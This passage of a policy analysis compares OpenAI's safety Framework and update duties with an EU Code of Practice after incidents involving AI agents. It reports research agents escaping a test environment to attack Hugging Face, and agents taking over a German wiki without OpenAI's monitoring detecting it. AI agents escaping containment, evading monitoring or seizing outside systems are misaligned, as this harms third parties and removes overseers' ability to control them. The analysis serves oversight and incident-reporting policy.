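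| Reassess the Framework | Only if the attack was likely to show that some model's risks were unacceptable | Nothing |

The duty to update is the most interesting one, because the attack might have undermined the justification for models that had no part in it. OpenAI gave a reasonable answer in *Path to Astra*, a statement published shortly before that model's release. It reported that, based on later tests, it believed the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, a customer could not have caused the same thing with a released model, and the justification for those models might still hold.

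That answer depends entirely on the safeguards, but the attack was evidence about the risk without them. It showed what a group of agents might attempt when their restraints fail. If OpenAI's reports had assumed that its agents would stay inside a test environment, their estimate of the risk without safeguards was too low, and safety depended more on the safeguards than the reports suggested. OpenAI's tests after the attack would belong in an updated report, along with an explanation of why they resemble the real attack closely enough.

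OpenAI's published rules for updates are narrower than the Code's. It lists a serious incident as an example of grounds for an update, whereas the Code also mentions near misses and incidents involving similar models. It promises a check every six months to "determine whether" its most capable models need an update, while the Code makes the update itself the default. OpenAI would also skip the update if a model's capabilities had not materially changed, but the Code allows this only if the model's tendencies and access to tools have not changed either. This difference matters because the attack depended on the agents' tendencies and access as well as their capabilities. The full Framework may follow the Code more closely than the public summary does.

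The Framework might also apply to the research model. OpenAI says its process covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get round oversight. An agent that escapes from a test environment seems to be such a case, but OpenAI has not said whether it assessed the model under the Framework before the test.

OpenAI applied the lessons to Astra, which was not involved in the attack. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests and respect restrictions more reliably, and added monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised. These changes would naturally belong in Astra's Model Report. The Commission has since asked OpenAI how recent incidents changed its risk assessments, so the AI Office may know whether OpenAI updated any reports for models already on sale.

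The Office would be relying on OpenAI's own account of the causes. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident. Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack voluntarily, within limits that left important questions open. Californian officials said that the attack did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) stated that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

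A second incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, shows that a company may also not know it has something to report. Outside researchers found the breakout, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught. Until then, OpenAI had no reason to reopen any justification that the incident might have undermined. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the EU, and The Next Web took the Commission's insistence on precise remedies as a sign that officials were reading the substance.
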